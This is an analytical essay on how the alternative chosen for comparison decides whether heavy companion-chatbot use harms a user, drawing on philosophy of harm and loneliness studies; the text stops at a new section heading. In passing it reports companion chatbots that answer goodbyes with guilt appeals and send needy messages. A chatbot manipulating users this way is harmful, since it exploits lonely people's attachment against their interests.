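# Choosing the counterfactual when judging whether heavy chatbot use harms a user

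## What it means for chatbot use to harm someone

People use chatbots mostly for searching and for work, but some use them for company, and a few of those do so for hours a day. Researchers, developers and the public disagree about whether such heavy use harms people, partly because some of the facts are unsettled and partly because they compare the use with different alternatives. To call the use harmful is to say that the person would be better off with something else in its place, and people tend not to say what that alternative is.

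Take Jill Smola, whom CBS News interviewed for *Older Americans turning to AI-powered chatbots for companionship*. She is 75, a widow with a lung condition, and lives alone in Orlando. She spent her working life as an aide to old people, doing puzzles with them so that they would have somebody to talk to. Now she can't drive, rarely leaves home, and can go weeks without seeing anyone. For up to five hours a day she talks to ElliQ, an AI companion that plays trivia with her and takes her on "visits" to exotic places. (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, presents the device as a connection to family members as well as a companion.)

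Whether Smola's five hours a day with ElliQ harm her depends on what they are compared with. They look bad compared with a week of regular visitors, but Smola isn't turning visitors away. She told CBS that she would rather talk to a human being but can't, except by phone. Compared with weeks without visitors, the five hours look good, and she calls ElliQ the best thing that happened to her. Thalia Porteny, an ethicist at Columbia University, worried in the same piece that relying on such chatbots could leave people more isolated. That worry requires a third comparison, with the life Smola might have some time from now if she had never started using ElliQ.

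All three judgements could be correct together. "Does it harm her?" is incomplete in roughly the way that "Is Orlando far?" is incomplete.

Polls can also leave out the comparison. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. They found that 39 percent thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, 19 percent thought they do more to help, and 27 percent weren't sure. The reported wording doesn't say what respondents should compare chatbot use with. Someone who compares it with dinner with friends and someone who compares it with being home alone could agree about everything chatbots do and still give opposite answers. The poll can't show how much of the split comes from this difference.

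### The counterfactual comparative account

The counterfactual comparative account, in a standard formulation, holds that an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023, *Doing Harm*). The counterfactual is the situation that would have held if the event had not happened, or had happened differently. Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, made such a comparison a condition of harm in a theory meant for the law. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, defended the account against five objections and argued that context affects which comparison is relevant.

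One of Feinberg's examples shows how much the comparison matters. A boy falls from a cliff towards certain death on the rocks. As he falls, his hand touches a bare wire that an electric company has negligently left live, and the current kills him at once. The company's negligence did harm him, but without the wire he would have lived only about a second longer, and Feinberg thinks this makes the harm much less grave. If the boy had been standing safely on the ground when he touched the wire, he would have lost decades of life.

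Northcott (2015) argues in *Harm and Causation* that every claim of harm has the form "this rather than that", even when the speaker leaves out the second half. One event can harm a person relative to one alternative but not another. In his example, sipping hemlock harmed Socrates relative to sipping wine, but not relative to guzzling the hemlock. Once someone specifies the alternative, the claim of harm is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened. Similarly, five hours of chatbot use a day can be compared with one hour or with none, and there is no reason to expect the two comparisons to give the same answer about harm.

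Some philosophers think this makes harm depend too much on which comparison we choose. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, criticizes Alastair Norcross's view that an act can turn out worse than one alternative and better than another, with no further fact about whether it harmed anybody. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replied that Eggleston's preferred account has some of the same supposed problems. The dispute matters little for chatbots, because even if a theory privileges one comparison, somebody still has to work out what that comparison is for Smola.

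### The comparison as a formula

In symbols:

effect on person *i* against alternative *c* = W_i(use) − W_i(c)

W_i(use) is person *i*'s wellbeing with the chatbot use, and W_i(c) is what their wellbeing would be with the alternative *c*, which is whatever would replace the use in their life. Relative to *c*, the use harms the person if W_i(use) − W_i(c) is negative and benefits them if it is positive. Calculating this difference requires choosing a *c*, such as time with friends, an evening alone, a better-designed chatbot or less use of the same one.

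Defining W also requires decisions, such as what period it covers. Northcott discusses a case from the philosopher Matthew Hanser, in which a television hero shatters his legs in an accident and receives bionic ones that outperform the originals. The accident was bad for him that week but good for him in the long run. Northcott sees no contradiction, because these are effects on two different quantities. Likewise, an hour with a chatbot could improve a user's mood that night but lower their wellbeing the next year if it replaces time with other people.

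Judging harm also requires choosing a scale for wellbeing. Hanser objected that comparative accounts measure harm only by the size of a loss, when the same loss seems to matter more to someone it pushes below a threshold into being badly off. Northcott replies that, if so, the two losses weren't equal in wellbeing, and the measure that rated them equal was a poor one. That seems right, but it means that anyone who reads W off a questionnaire has to show that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in wellbeing. Two points on a loneliness scale may be a much bigger difference in wellbeing for Smola than for a student with a bad week.

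W_i(c) poses the serious practical problem. If Smola spent last Tuesday talking to ElliQ, nobody can observe how she would have fared that day without it. Observing her without ElliQ next Tuesday doesn't solve this, because her breathing may be worse by then or her daughter may have rung. One of the two terms is always missing for the same person at the same time, so researchers have to estimate it.

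Comparing a user with her own past is not a reliable way to judge whether a chatbot has harmed her. Northcott points out that a person who stops a surgeon from curing your blindness has harmed you, even though your sight is no worse than before. The comparison can also suggest harm where there was none. Someone whose illness is advancing may feel worse after a year with a companion device than she did before, but still better than she would have felt without it.

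Researchers can't observe how a user would have fared without the chatbot, so they usually estimate it from other people. They randomly assign some people a chatbot, give the others something else, and compare the groups' average outcomes. Elizabeth Broadbent, a professor of psychological medicine at the University of Auckland who has studied ElliQ, called for such a trial in a news report, *New AI improves companion robots with conversation personalization*. Researchers running such a trial must still decide what to give the comparison group.

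### Ana and Ben

In this invented example, an evening with friends rates 7 for everybody on a scale from 0 to 10, an evening with a chatbot rates 5, and an evening alone rates 3. Ana and Ben both spend the evening with a chatbot. Ana would otherwise have seen friends, while Ben, who is housebound, would have been alone.

| Person | What would have happened otherwise | W(use) | W(c) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
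| Ana | Evening with friends | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Ben | Evening alone | 5 | 3 | +2 |

An observer who saw the two of them that evening would find no difference. Northcott uses a case with the same structure, again from Hanser, in which two people have equally dim sight, one because of an accident and the other because a surgeon partly cured total blindness. Most people say that only the accident victim has been harmed.

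An average effect can hide these differences. Suppose an experiment recruits equal numbers of people like Ana and people like Ben, gives half of each group a chatbot, and lets the rest spend the evening as they normally would. The average effect is zero, even though the chatbot leaves those like Ana two points worse off and those like Ben two points better off. If the experimenters instead send the comparison group out with friends, the average effect is −2, but this compares Ben's evening with one he could not have had. If they have the comparison group sit alone, the average effect is +2, which leaves out the dinner Ana missed.

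### Feeling bad, being worse off because of it, and having something better

Arguments about chatbots and harm often run together three things that the example keeps apart.

Whether a person feels bad depends only on W_i(use), and it doesn't settle whether they were harmed. Ana may have had a pleasant evening and still have been harmed. In an example that Northcott borrows, an injury reduces a Nobel prize winner's mind from exceptional to very good. The injury harmed the laureate, who is still doing better than nearly everyone. Ben may be miserable on many evenings for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

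To tell whether chatbot use caused a bad feeling, we need to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and a correlation doesn't provide that comparison. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Those who used AI as a companion also reported more loneliness. The Gallup researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led people to the AI, whether the AI affected their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. If lonely people were more likely to sign up, the survey would show the same pattern even if the AI harmed no one.

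Whether something better was available is a separate question, and the account has a known weakness in handling it. Carlson and colleagues discuss a case in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the account Batman's decision harms him, though most people would say that Batman merely failed to do him a favour. Klocksiem tried to make this result easier to accept by separating the claim that there is a harm from the claim that somebody did harm. Carlson and colleagues argue that this separation fails, since anyone who does something that is a harm to you has done you harm. They also describe a case in which Batman gives Robin good clubs when he would otherwise have given him better ones. On the account, this generous act is a harm.

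Companion chatbots can be in the same position. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off overall than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By that definition, Ben's chatbot, which lifts him from 3 to 5, harms him if a better design would have lifted him to 6. Knox and colleagues also say they don't treat a failure to benefit as a harm, and it isn't obvious how to hold both positions about Ben. But "Ben could have had better" and "Ben would have been better off without it" are clearly separate complaints. If his town could send a visitor but never does, the complaint is against the town, unless the chatbot is the reason the visitor doesn't come.

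Another weakness is pre-emption, where a second cause would have brought about the same result. Hanser imagines a loan shark who breaks a man's legs just before hired thugs arrive to do the same. The man's legs would have been broken anyway, yet people say that the loan shark harmed him. Suppose that without this chatbot Ana would have spent the evening on a rival app that was just as absorbing. Measured against what would have happened, the chatbot's effect is zero, and the maker of every app on the market can offer the same excuse. Northcott admits that pre-emption is still a problem for counterfactual theories, though he notes that people's verdicts shift with the framing even when the cases have the same structure. With chatbots it helps to state both results, zero against the rival app and −2 against the friends.

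### Heavy use, loneliness and isolation

Heavy use means chatbot use that is long or frequent for the population under study, so the threshold varies by population. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026), 16 percent of US adults said they used chatbots several times a day or more. The figure was 23 percent among people aged 30 to 49 and 4 percent among those 65 and over. A 70-year-old who talks to a chatbot once a day is in the top 7 percent of that age group by frequency of use, while about a third of adults under 50 use one at least that often. Frequency is also a poor measure of duration, since a dozen quick questions take far less time than Smola's five hours.

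Loneliness is the feeling of lacking connection, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Isolation is having little actual contact with other people, whether or not one minds. A student in a crowded house can be lonely without being isolated. Smola is isolated by any reasonable standard, but it is less certain how lonely she is with ElliQ in the room, since she says she always has somebody around. News coverage tends to blur the two. CBS News, for example, supports the statement that loneliness is rampant by citing the share of older adults who feel isolated. The difference matters for W because a chatbot could relieve loneliness while leaving isolation unchanged or making it worse. Smola's praise for how ElliQ makes her feel is therefore compatible with Porteny's worry about human contact.

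Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company depend heavily on the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, 4 percent of US adults used them for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a figure of 27 percent of US adults who use the internet, but for the broader category of "significant emotional or social interactions", which includes confiding, advice on important life issues and role-play. About a third of that group consider the chatbot a friend. Among the young people in the Gallup survey, 33 percent had used AI as a companion.

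When a young person turns to a chatbot on a lonely evening, it may well replace TikTok rather than time with friends. About 93 percent of everyone in the survey had at least one strong in-person friendship, but six in ten also said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely. Gault reports that those who scroll to cope found it about as helpful as those who spend time with people in person found that company.

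## Which alternative should count

Ben's evening with the chatbot rated 5. Otherwise he would have sat alone, which would have rated 3. The table gives invented ratings, on the same scale from 0 to 10, for seven of the many other things people might compare his evening with.

| Alternative to Ben's evening | W(c) | Effect of the chatbot | Who has most reason to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evening with good friends | 7 | −2 | A clinician setting long-term goals |
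| What Ben would actually have done (sat alone) | 3 | +2 | Ben or his clinician, looking back |
| Being alone | 3 | +2 | A developer checking that the chatbot does anything for people |
| A radio play | 4 | +1 | Ben, choosing how to spend the evening |
| An hour with the chatbot, then the radio | 5 | 0 | Ben or his clinician, setting a limit |
| A better-designed chatbot | 6 | −1 | The developer, or a regulator |
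| A visitor the town could send but doesn't | 7 | −2 | Whoever funds Ben's care |

Each comparison suits some purpose, but it is a mistake to use a number from one row to answer another row's question.

Many people who worry about heavy use are comparing it with good human relationships. A clinician planning Ben's next year can use the two-point gap to see how much he is missing. The gap doesn't help decide whether he should switch the chatbot off tonight, because that would take him down to 3 rather than up to 7. The comparison can also make human relationships look better than they are. Knox and colleagues call them a "more complex counterfactual" because they end through death, distance and conflict, and it is unclear whether those endings do less harm than a companion that never leaves.

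To find out what the chatbot did for Ben, he or his clinician needs to know what he would have done without it. Comparing against that alternative is a poor way to judge the company, because the more miserable its users' lives are, the better its product looks. It is also a poor guide for whoever funds Ben's care, because it takes his lack of visitors for granted. Comparing chatbot use with being alone gives the same result for Ben, but not for Ana, who had friends to see. A developer can use that comparison to check that the chatbot is better than nothing, but not to estimate its effect on users in general, many of whom would have had company.

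Comparing the chatbot with a radio play helps to show whether Ben gains from the conversation or just from having something to do. That is useful to Ben and to anyone paying for his subscription. But even a chatbot that helps more than a radio play could keep Ana from her friends.

Comparing heavy use with lighter use helps people who set limits, such as parents or developers deciding when an app should suggest a break. The results don't carry over to quitting. Knox and colleagues cite two social media experiments, one on cutting back and one on quitting. Hunt and colleagues (2018) limited people to 30 minutes a day, and their loneliness and depression fell over three weeks. Allcott and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and their wellbeing rose. With a chatbot, the first hour might do Ben all the good and the fifth might cut into his sleep, so that five hours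 are worse than one but still better than none. A comparison with lighter use also needs to specify what the user does with the freed hours.

A developer needs to know what else it could have built, and a town council what else it could pay for. Ben can't get the better chatbot or a visitor tonight. If a writer tells him that his chatbot harms him, meaning that it is a point worse than the one its maker should have built, he may delete it and end up alone and two points worse off. The council could make the opposite mistake by comparing the chatbot with solitude, recording a two-point gain and dropping the idea of sending visitors.

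### The two-world definition

Knox and colleagues build two of these comparisons into their definition of harm. In symbols, a companion harms person *i* if

W_i(use) < W_i(no companion) or W_i(use) < W_i(more responsible design)

Ben's chatbot passes the first test but fails the second, so it counts as harming him even though taking it away would make him worse off.

Knox and colleagues rely on the comparison with a better design. One trait they discuss is that relationships with AI companions have no natural end. They find the comparison with human relationships unclear, so they compare these companions with one that grows more independent over time or whose story comes to a close. They write that establishing harm "requires only one viable counterfactual". Another trait is attachment anxiety, where a companion sends needy messages or reacts badly when the user mentions other people. For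 this trait, the alternative is a companion that wishes the user a good time with friends.

A developer can release nothing or release something better, so the definition suits a paper that ends in design recommendations. It suits Ben less well, because the only one of these two options open to him is going without the chatbot.

A test that compares a chatbot with a better design needs some limit on how good that design may be. Without one, every chatbot would count as harming its users, because somebody can always imagine an improvement. Knox and colleagues ask for alternatives that are "viable" and "realistic", and the result depends heavily on how strictly one reads those words.

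They don't count failure to benefit as harm because such a failure "might also feature in the relevant counterfactual". That exclusion doesn't help here. If the better companion would have failed Ben in the same way, the comparison already shows no difference. If it would have helped him, the failure doesn't feature in the counterfactual, and Ben is worse off than he would have been, which is a harm by their definition.

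The exclusion probably rests on a sound intuition, which two possible explanations for Ben's missing point illustrate. In one, the chatbot would give him a 6, but it pleads with him to stay whenever he says goodnight, and the guilt lowers his score to 5. (This is realistic. Knox and colleagues cite an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues, who found that popular companions commonly answer a goodbye with guilt appeals or hints about what the user will miss.) In the other, the chatbot never pleads, but it lacks a feature that would let his sister join the conversation and would have raised his score to 6. Most people would call the pleading a harm and the missing feature a failure to benefit. Yet both cases compare a 5 with a 6, so subtraction can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires some view of what Ben could fairly expect from a chatbot, which the definition doesn't include.

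### Taking whatever would have happened

Some philosophers would say that the alternative is a matter of fact, not choice: it is whatever would have happened if the person hadn't used the chatbot. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, states the view this way: an event harms someone if she is worse off than in the nearest world, the possible world most like ours in which the event doesn't occur. On this view, Ana's chatbot use is compared with time with friends and Ben's with time alone, no matter who is judging.

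This works only once someone has specified which event to remove. If Ben talks to a chatbot for five hours, the most similar world in which he doesn't is presumably one in which he talks to it for four hours and fifty minutes. Comparing those two worlds gives us almost no evidence about whether he would be better off without the chatbot.

The nearest world can also be the wrong comparison when it is worse only because the agent came close to doing something worse. In a case invented by Norcross, Bobby Knight, a basketball coach with a famous temper, chokes a woman who has irritated him. Only his anger-management classes have kept him from doing something worse, so in the nearest world where he doesn't choke her, he assaults her more violently. Comparing the two worlds implies that choking her benefits her, which is absurd. Eggleston finds the case convincing even though he rejects Norcross's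 own theory. By the same comparison, a chatbot company would get credit for benefiting its users if it had nearly released a more manipulative version.

Carlson's own objection is that harm, on this reading, no longer guides action. In his example, you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting the first wins $1,000, but if you hadn't hit it, you would have hit the thin ring around it, which pays $1,200 but which you aren't skilled enough to aim for. Hitting the second wins $100, and if you hadn't hit it, you would have won nothing. So hitting the first board harms you and hitting the second benefits you, though you have no reason to prefer the second.

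Something similar could happen to Ana with two apps, one good and one dull. Suppose she would rate an evening with the good app a 6, but without it she would have grown restless and gone out to see friends, which she would rate a 7. She would rate an evening with the dull app a 4, but without it she would have dozed off, which she would rate a 3. The good app harms her and the dull one benefits her, but if she is going to use one of them, it should be the good one.

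Carlson considers a repair that compares an action with the best one open to the agent, an idea he traces to Melinda Roberts. This gives the right answer about the darts, but it makes everything short of the best option harmful. Knox and colleagues' comparison with a better design has much the same effect on developers. Carlson also points out that the repair covers only actions, so the original problem remains for events nobody chooses, such as how a coin lands.

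Eggleston prefers to compare an act with what would happen if the agent did nothing, or weren't there. He defends both versions with a case of Norcross's in which a victim will suffer agony unless somebody presses one of a hundred buttons. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly and button 0 removes it. The agent presses 99. Eggleston accepts that she has benefited the victim, however badly her choice reflects on her. Norcross replies by adding a bystander who would have pressed 0 but left on seeing the agent at the controls. The first version still implies that she benefited the victim, who would have suffered slightly more if she had done nothing, but the second now implies that she harmed him, because the bystander would have prevented all his suffering if she hadn't been there.

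Markets have many such bystanders. If a company had built its companion app but never released it, Ben might have had no companion, whereas if the company had never existed, a rival might have sold him a better one. Knox and colleagues' "world without the AI companion" could be either. The facts determine what would have happened only once we decide what to remove, and they don't settle that decision.

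### Letting the conversation decide

Norcross thinks that nothing outside the conversation in which people discuss an act picks out a single alternative to compare it with. As Carlson describes it, Norcross's *Harming In Context* (2005) holds that facts about harm are just facts about how the outcomes of different actions compare. His *Morality by Degrees* (2020), which Eggleston quotes, says that an act harms a person if and only if it leaves her worse off than if the agent had performed "the appropriate alternative". The conversation helps to settle which alternative is appropriate.

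In his example, Norcross's father leaves him half the estate in a will. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none. People discussing his plans for investing the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, while people discussing how badly he treated his father can truly say that it benefited him. Similarly, Ben's sister might be talking about moving closer to him while his nurse is remembering how he was before the chatbot. They could give opposite verdicts on the same evening and both be right.

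Eggleston objects that this allows odd remarks, such as "Yesterday I called it a harm, and what I said was true, but it wasn't a harm." Norcross replies that other words, such as "polite", also depend on a standard that shifts with the conversation, and that the verdict seldom changes. If he pokes Eggleston in the eye with a sharp stick, people in almost any conversation will compare the poke with something better, and so call it a harm.

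A poke in the eye is worse than nearly any alternative, so the choice of alternative rarely affects whether we judge it harmful. Ben's evening is better than some alternatives and worse than others, so a small change in the comparison can reverse the verdict. People who argue about companion apps also rarely compare them with the same alternative.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, asks whose context determines which alternatives count. If someone hears on Wednesday a recording of what a speaker said on Tuesday about an act on Monday, the agent, the speaker and the listener may all have different alternatives in mind. Mentioning an alternative also does not make it appropriate. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a defence lawyer who argues that his client did a good deed by killing three people when he could have killed five. A chatbot company that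 opens its advertisement with a lonely widow is similarly choosing a comparison that favours it, though the comparison may be fair in her case.

Norcross accepts that the alternatives people mention may not be the appropriate ones, but he gives no method for identifying those that are. His 2025 reply appeals to what people could reasonably expect in the circumstances. That seems like the right approach, but two people in the same conversation can disagree about what is reasonable to expect, and then the conversation doesn't settle which alternative is appropriate.

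Sinnott-Armstrong would drop "appropriate". He would say that the chatbot is worse for Ben than an evening with friends and better than an evening alone, and suspend judgement on whether it harms him apart from any such comparison. He admits that this can disappoint people who want advice. A donor who asks whether to give $1,000 learns that she should give it rather than $100, but shouldn't give it rather than $10,000. Ben's answer is more useful to him than the donor's is to her, because he knows that he can't spend the evening with friends.

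### Setting a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, put what a person could fairly expect into the definition itself. Their subject is autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. They give every possible outcome a utility *u* between 0 and 1, and add a default utility *d* on the same scale. Let *X* = *x* be the event in question and *o* the actual outcome. The event harms the person if there is another value *x′* that *X* could have taken, and another outcome *o′*, such that

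H1: u(o) < d

H2: *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x′* causes *o* rather than *o′*, and u(o) < u(o′)

H2 resembles the ordinary counterfactual account but uses a more elaborate notion of cause. H1 adds the requirement that the person end up below the default.

With the default as the comparison, Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs he had bought for him. Robin had no particular claim to any clubs, so the default is his life without them, and H1 fails. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received a new set at the start of every season, the default would plausibly include clubs, and Batman would have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues treat tipping the same way. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

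To apply this to Ben, we can divide his ratings by ten. If the default is an evening alone, at 0.3, his 0.5 is above it, so the chatbot doesn't harm him, however good the alternatives were. If he could fairly expect a chatbot that doesn't plead, the default in the pleading case is 0.6, and the pleading chatbot harms him. If he had no claim to a feature for including his sister, the default in that case is 0.5, so H1 fails and the developer has only failed to benefit him. Knox and colleagues wanted this distinction between harming and failing to benefit, but couldn't get it from subtraction.

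The definition also helps with pre-emption. Suppose again that without the chatbot Ana would have spent the evening on an equally absorbing rival app, so a plain comparison shows no effect. Beckers and colleagues allow us to hold some actual facts fixed while we change the event. If we take away the chatbot but hold fixed that Ana did not use the rival app, she sees her friends. The chatbot therefore caused an evening of 0.5 rather than 0.7, and with a default of 0.7 it harmed her. They treat a case about Batman the same way. He dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, and the heart attack still harms him.

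If the rival app would have given Ana an even worse evening, Beckers and colleagues would still call the chatbot's effect a harm, but not a "strict" harm. Strict harm also requires condition H3, that u(o) ≤ u(o″), where *o″* is what would really have followed from *x′*. When H3 fails, the company can argue that it was justified in causing the harm because the alternative would have been worse.

Besides choosing a default, someone has to list the values that *X* could have taken. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her from a river. If the only other option was no rescue, Veronica hasn't harmed Betty. If Veronica could have rescued Betty without breaking her arm, the answer depends on the default. Likewise, even with a default of 0.6, the chatbot doesn't harm Ben if the only other option is having no chatbot, because H2 then fails.

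Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for setting the default, *d*. They expect reasonable people to disagree about it, and they consider it a strength of their definition that it shows where they disagree. They describe a hospital whose automated system reads brain scans more accurately than humans do overall, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares his death with what would have happened if a human had read the scan, since a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Beckers and colleagues analyse this as a disagreement about the default.

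Their examples suggest basing the default on what a person has a claim to (the clubs) or on what is customary (the tip). Neither gives much guidance on companion chatbots yet. Knox and colleagues list the lack of established norms for relationships with AI among the causes of harm. Custom is also a doubtful guide when the custom is bad. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that if most firefighters are too lazy or selfish to rescue everyone they could, that doesn't excuse the next one who stops early. Similarly, even if most people in Ben's position get no visitors, that may not be a fair default for him. A low default can also hide a loss. At *d* = 0.4 the chatbot counts as not harming Ana, even though she missed an evening with friends because of it.

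Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. For a developer, the default action might be following an accepted code of practice, which is easier to write down than a utility between 0 and 1. Beckers and colleagues reply that anyone who performs the default action causes no harm by definition. But a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient with a rare and severe allergy has harmed the patient, even if the guidelines recommended it. Richens and colleagues object that a default utility produces false positives, because an action can cause an outcome below the default without being something we would want to call harmful.

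Separating harm from failure to benefit seems to require a default alternative. Choosing that default is a moral judgement about what people may expect from companies and from one another, which experiments on chatbots cannot settle.

### The objection from arbitrariness

A sceptic could reply that this makes harm a matter of taste, and that verdicts seem worthless if anyone can get any verdict by picking the alternative. The values in Ben's table range from −2 to +2. A company can compare its chatbot with solitude, a critic can compare it with friendship, and both can calculate the result honestly.

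The best reply is that somebody usually has a decision to make, and only the options open to that person count. Ben, deciding what to do tonight, can choose among the chatbot, a shorter session, the radio and doing nothing. Friends and better chatbots don't count because he can't choose them. The defence lawyer's trick fails for a related reason, which is that his client could have killed nobody, so the lawyer can't limit the comparison to killing five.

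Under this reply, people also can't justify their choices with each other's comparisons. When a company says that its users would otherwise be alone, that is a reason for Ben to keep using the chatbot and for the company not to withdraw it. It isn't a reason for the company to leave the pleading in, because the company could remove it tomorrow. The council can't treat Ben's solitude as fixed either if it has the money and staff to send a visitor. So it may be true at once that Ben should keep using the chatbot, that the company should change it, and that the council should send him a visitor.

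This seems to answer the objection for choices people have yet to make, though it leaves little need for the word "harm." Norcross says of the hundred buttons that once we have laid out every option and how good it is, calling the choice a harm or a benefit adds nothing we need to know.

People can still disagree about which alternatives were available. Beckers and colleagues discuss an autonomous car that finds a stationary car in its path, eight seconds away. The manufacturer assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to react, so it programmed the car either to do nothing or to steer into the safety fence. The car steers into the fence and injures the driver, Bob. The manufacturer argues that doing nothing would have injured him far more severely. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. The formal definition can be used to pinpoint their disagreement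 but not to settle it. A chatbot company might likewise argue that a less clingy companion would lose too many subscribers for the company to survive. Somebody then has to judge whether that makes the design unavailable or merely less profitable. A company shouldn't be able to rule out an alternative just by having planned badly.

People can also disagree about whether to count what someone could do or what he would do. Without the chatbot, Ben could turn on a radio play (4), but he would in fact sit and do nothing (3). When Ben is deciding for himself, it would be strange for him to treat his failure to turn on the radio as fixed. His clinician has better reason to treat it that way, since she has to predict what he will do if she tells him to give up the chatbot. But if she does so too readily, she may never suggest the radio.

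The reply also doesn't help much when the decisions are all in the past. A court deciding whether a chatbot harmed a user last year isn't choosing what the user should do tonight. It can reconstruct the options the company had or the options the user had, and the two may give different answers. To choose between them, the court needs a view about what the company owed the user, and people who agree on every rating in Ben's table can still disagree about that.

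## Trials that set a chatbot against a person, a diary, a game or ordinary life

Nobody can observe W_i(c) for a person who used the chatbot, but random assignment lets researchers estimate its average across a group. Since only chance decides who gets the chatbot and who gets some alternative *c*, the two groups should differ little in other respects. The second group's average wellbeing is then a fair estimate of how the first would have fared with *c*:

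average W in the chatbot group − average W in the comparison group ≈ average of [W_i(use) − W_i(c)]

Researchers pick *c* by choosing what the comparison group does, and random assignment makes the estimate fair for that *c*. It is solitude if the group sits in silence and company if the group chats with people. If the group carries on as usual, *c* varies from person to person, as it did for Ana and Ben. In the OpenAI and MIT trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), every group got a chatbot, so the results can't show how anyone would have fared without one.

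Trials of psychotherapy show how much a result can depend on the comparison group. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a review that pools many trials, found that group therapy did 0.89 standard deviations better than a waiting list or minimal attention, which is a large effect. The advantage was 0.28 over usual care and −0.12 over other structured activities, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The trials also differed in other ways, so the comparison group may not explain the whole spread. *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health* notes that disagreement about comparison groups led the US National Institutes of Health to form an expert panel on how to choose them.

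### One chatbot, three alternatives

In a 2024 working paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues compared a chatbot with several alternatives. In April 2023 they recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned each person to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion called Jessie, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Doing nothing meant being alone with one's thoughts, with no devices, people or pets. A fifth group chatted with Jessie after the researchers told them it was a person. Before and after, everyone answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire with items such as "I feel left out". Higher scores mean more loneliness.

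| What people did for 15 minutes | People analysed | Before | After | Change | Chatbot's change minus this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted with the AI companion | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 | |
| Chatted with another participant | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 | +0.35 |
| Used YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 | −3.69 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 | −11.67 |

The last column gives the difference, and a negative number favours the chatbot. The same 15 minutes with the same chatbot appear to have no added benefit compared with chatting to a person, but a large benefit compared with doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 0.25 standard deviations with the chatbot and 0.24 with the person.

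About 40% of the difference in loneliness between the chatbot group and the group that did nothing comes from the second group getting lonelier. Sitting for fifteen minutes without even a phone is also an unusual way to spend time when lonely, so YouTube is a more realistic alternative. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people beforehand which technologies they used to cope with loneliness, social media and YouTube were the most common answers, and nobody mentioned an AI companion.

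The comparison with YouTube is the least reliable. The working paper reports that loneliness fell significantly in the chatbot group and narrowly missed significance in the YouTube group (p = 0.064). That doesn't show that loneliness fell more in one group than in the other, and with 37 people in the YouTube group, a gap of 3.69 points could easily be due to chance. The groups also started at different levels of loneliness, and a lonelier group has more room to improve.

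The "person" in this experiment was a stranger from the same website who was also taking part for pay. A finding that a chatbot does as well as a paid stranger typing for 15 minutes doesn't show that it does as well as a friend.

De Freitas and colleagues also excluded 305 of their 601 participants for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question about the order of the surveys. They report that the results held when they included those people. Assignment to the human chat wasn't purely random, because anyone who waited a minute without finding a partner was moved to the group in which the chatbot posed as a person.

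A later experiment in the same paper compared the companion with a chatbot that could only do basic arithmetic, convert units and help with grammar. The companion reduced loneliness by half a standard deviation more. This comparison has the advantage that both groups spend their time typing to a machine, but few people would otherwise spend an evening with such a limited chatbot.

Jessie ran on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 variant several generations behind current models, and the experiment is more than three and a half years old. Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026) write in an editorial, *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities*, that research on models no longer in use is generally of historical interest. That is fair for the size of the chatbot's effect, since a newer model could raise or lower W(use). But a newer model wouldn't change how people feel after 15 minutes of YouTube or of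 nothing, so the choice between those alternatives would still matter.

### A fellow student or a one-sentence diary

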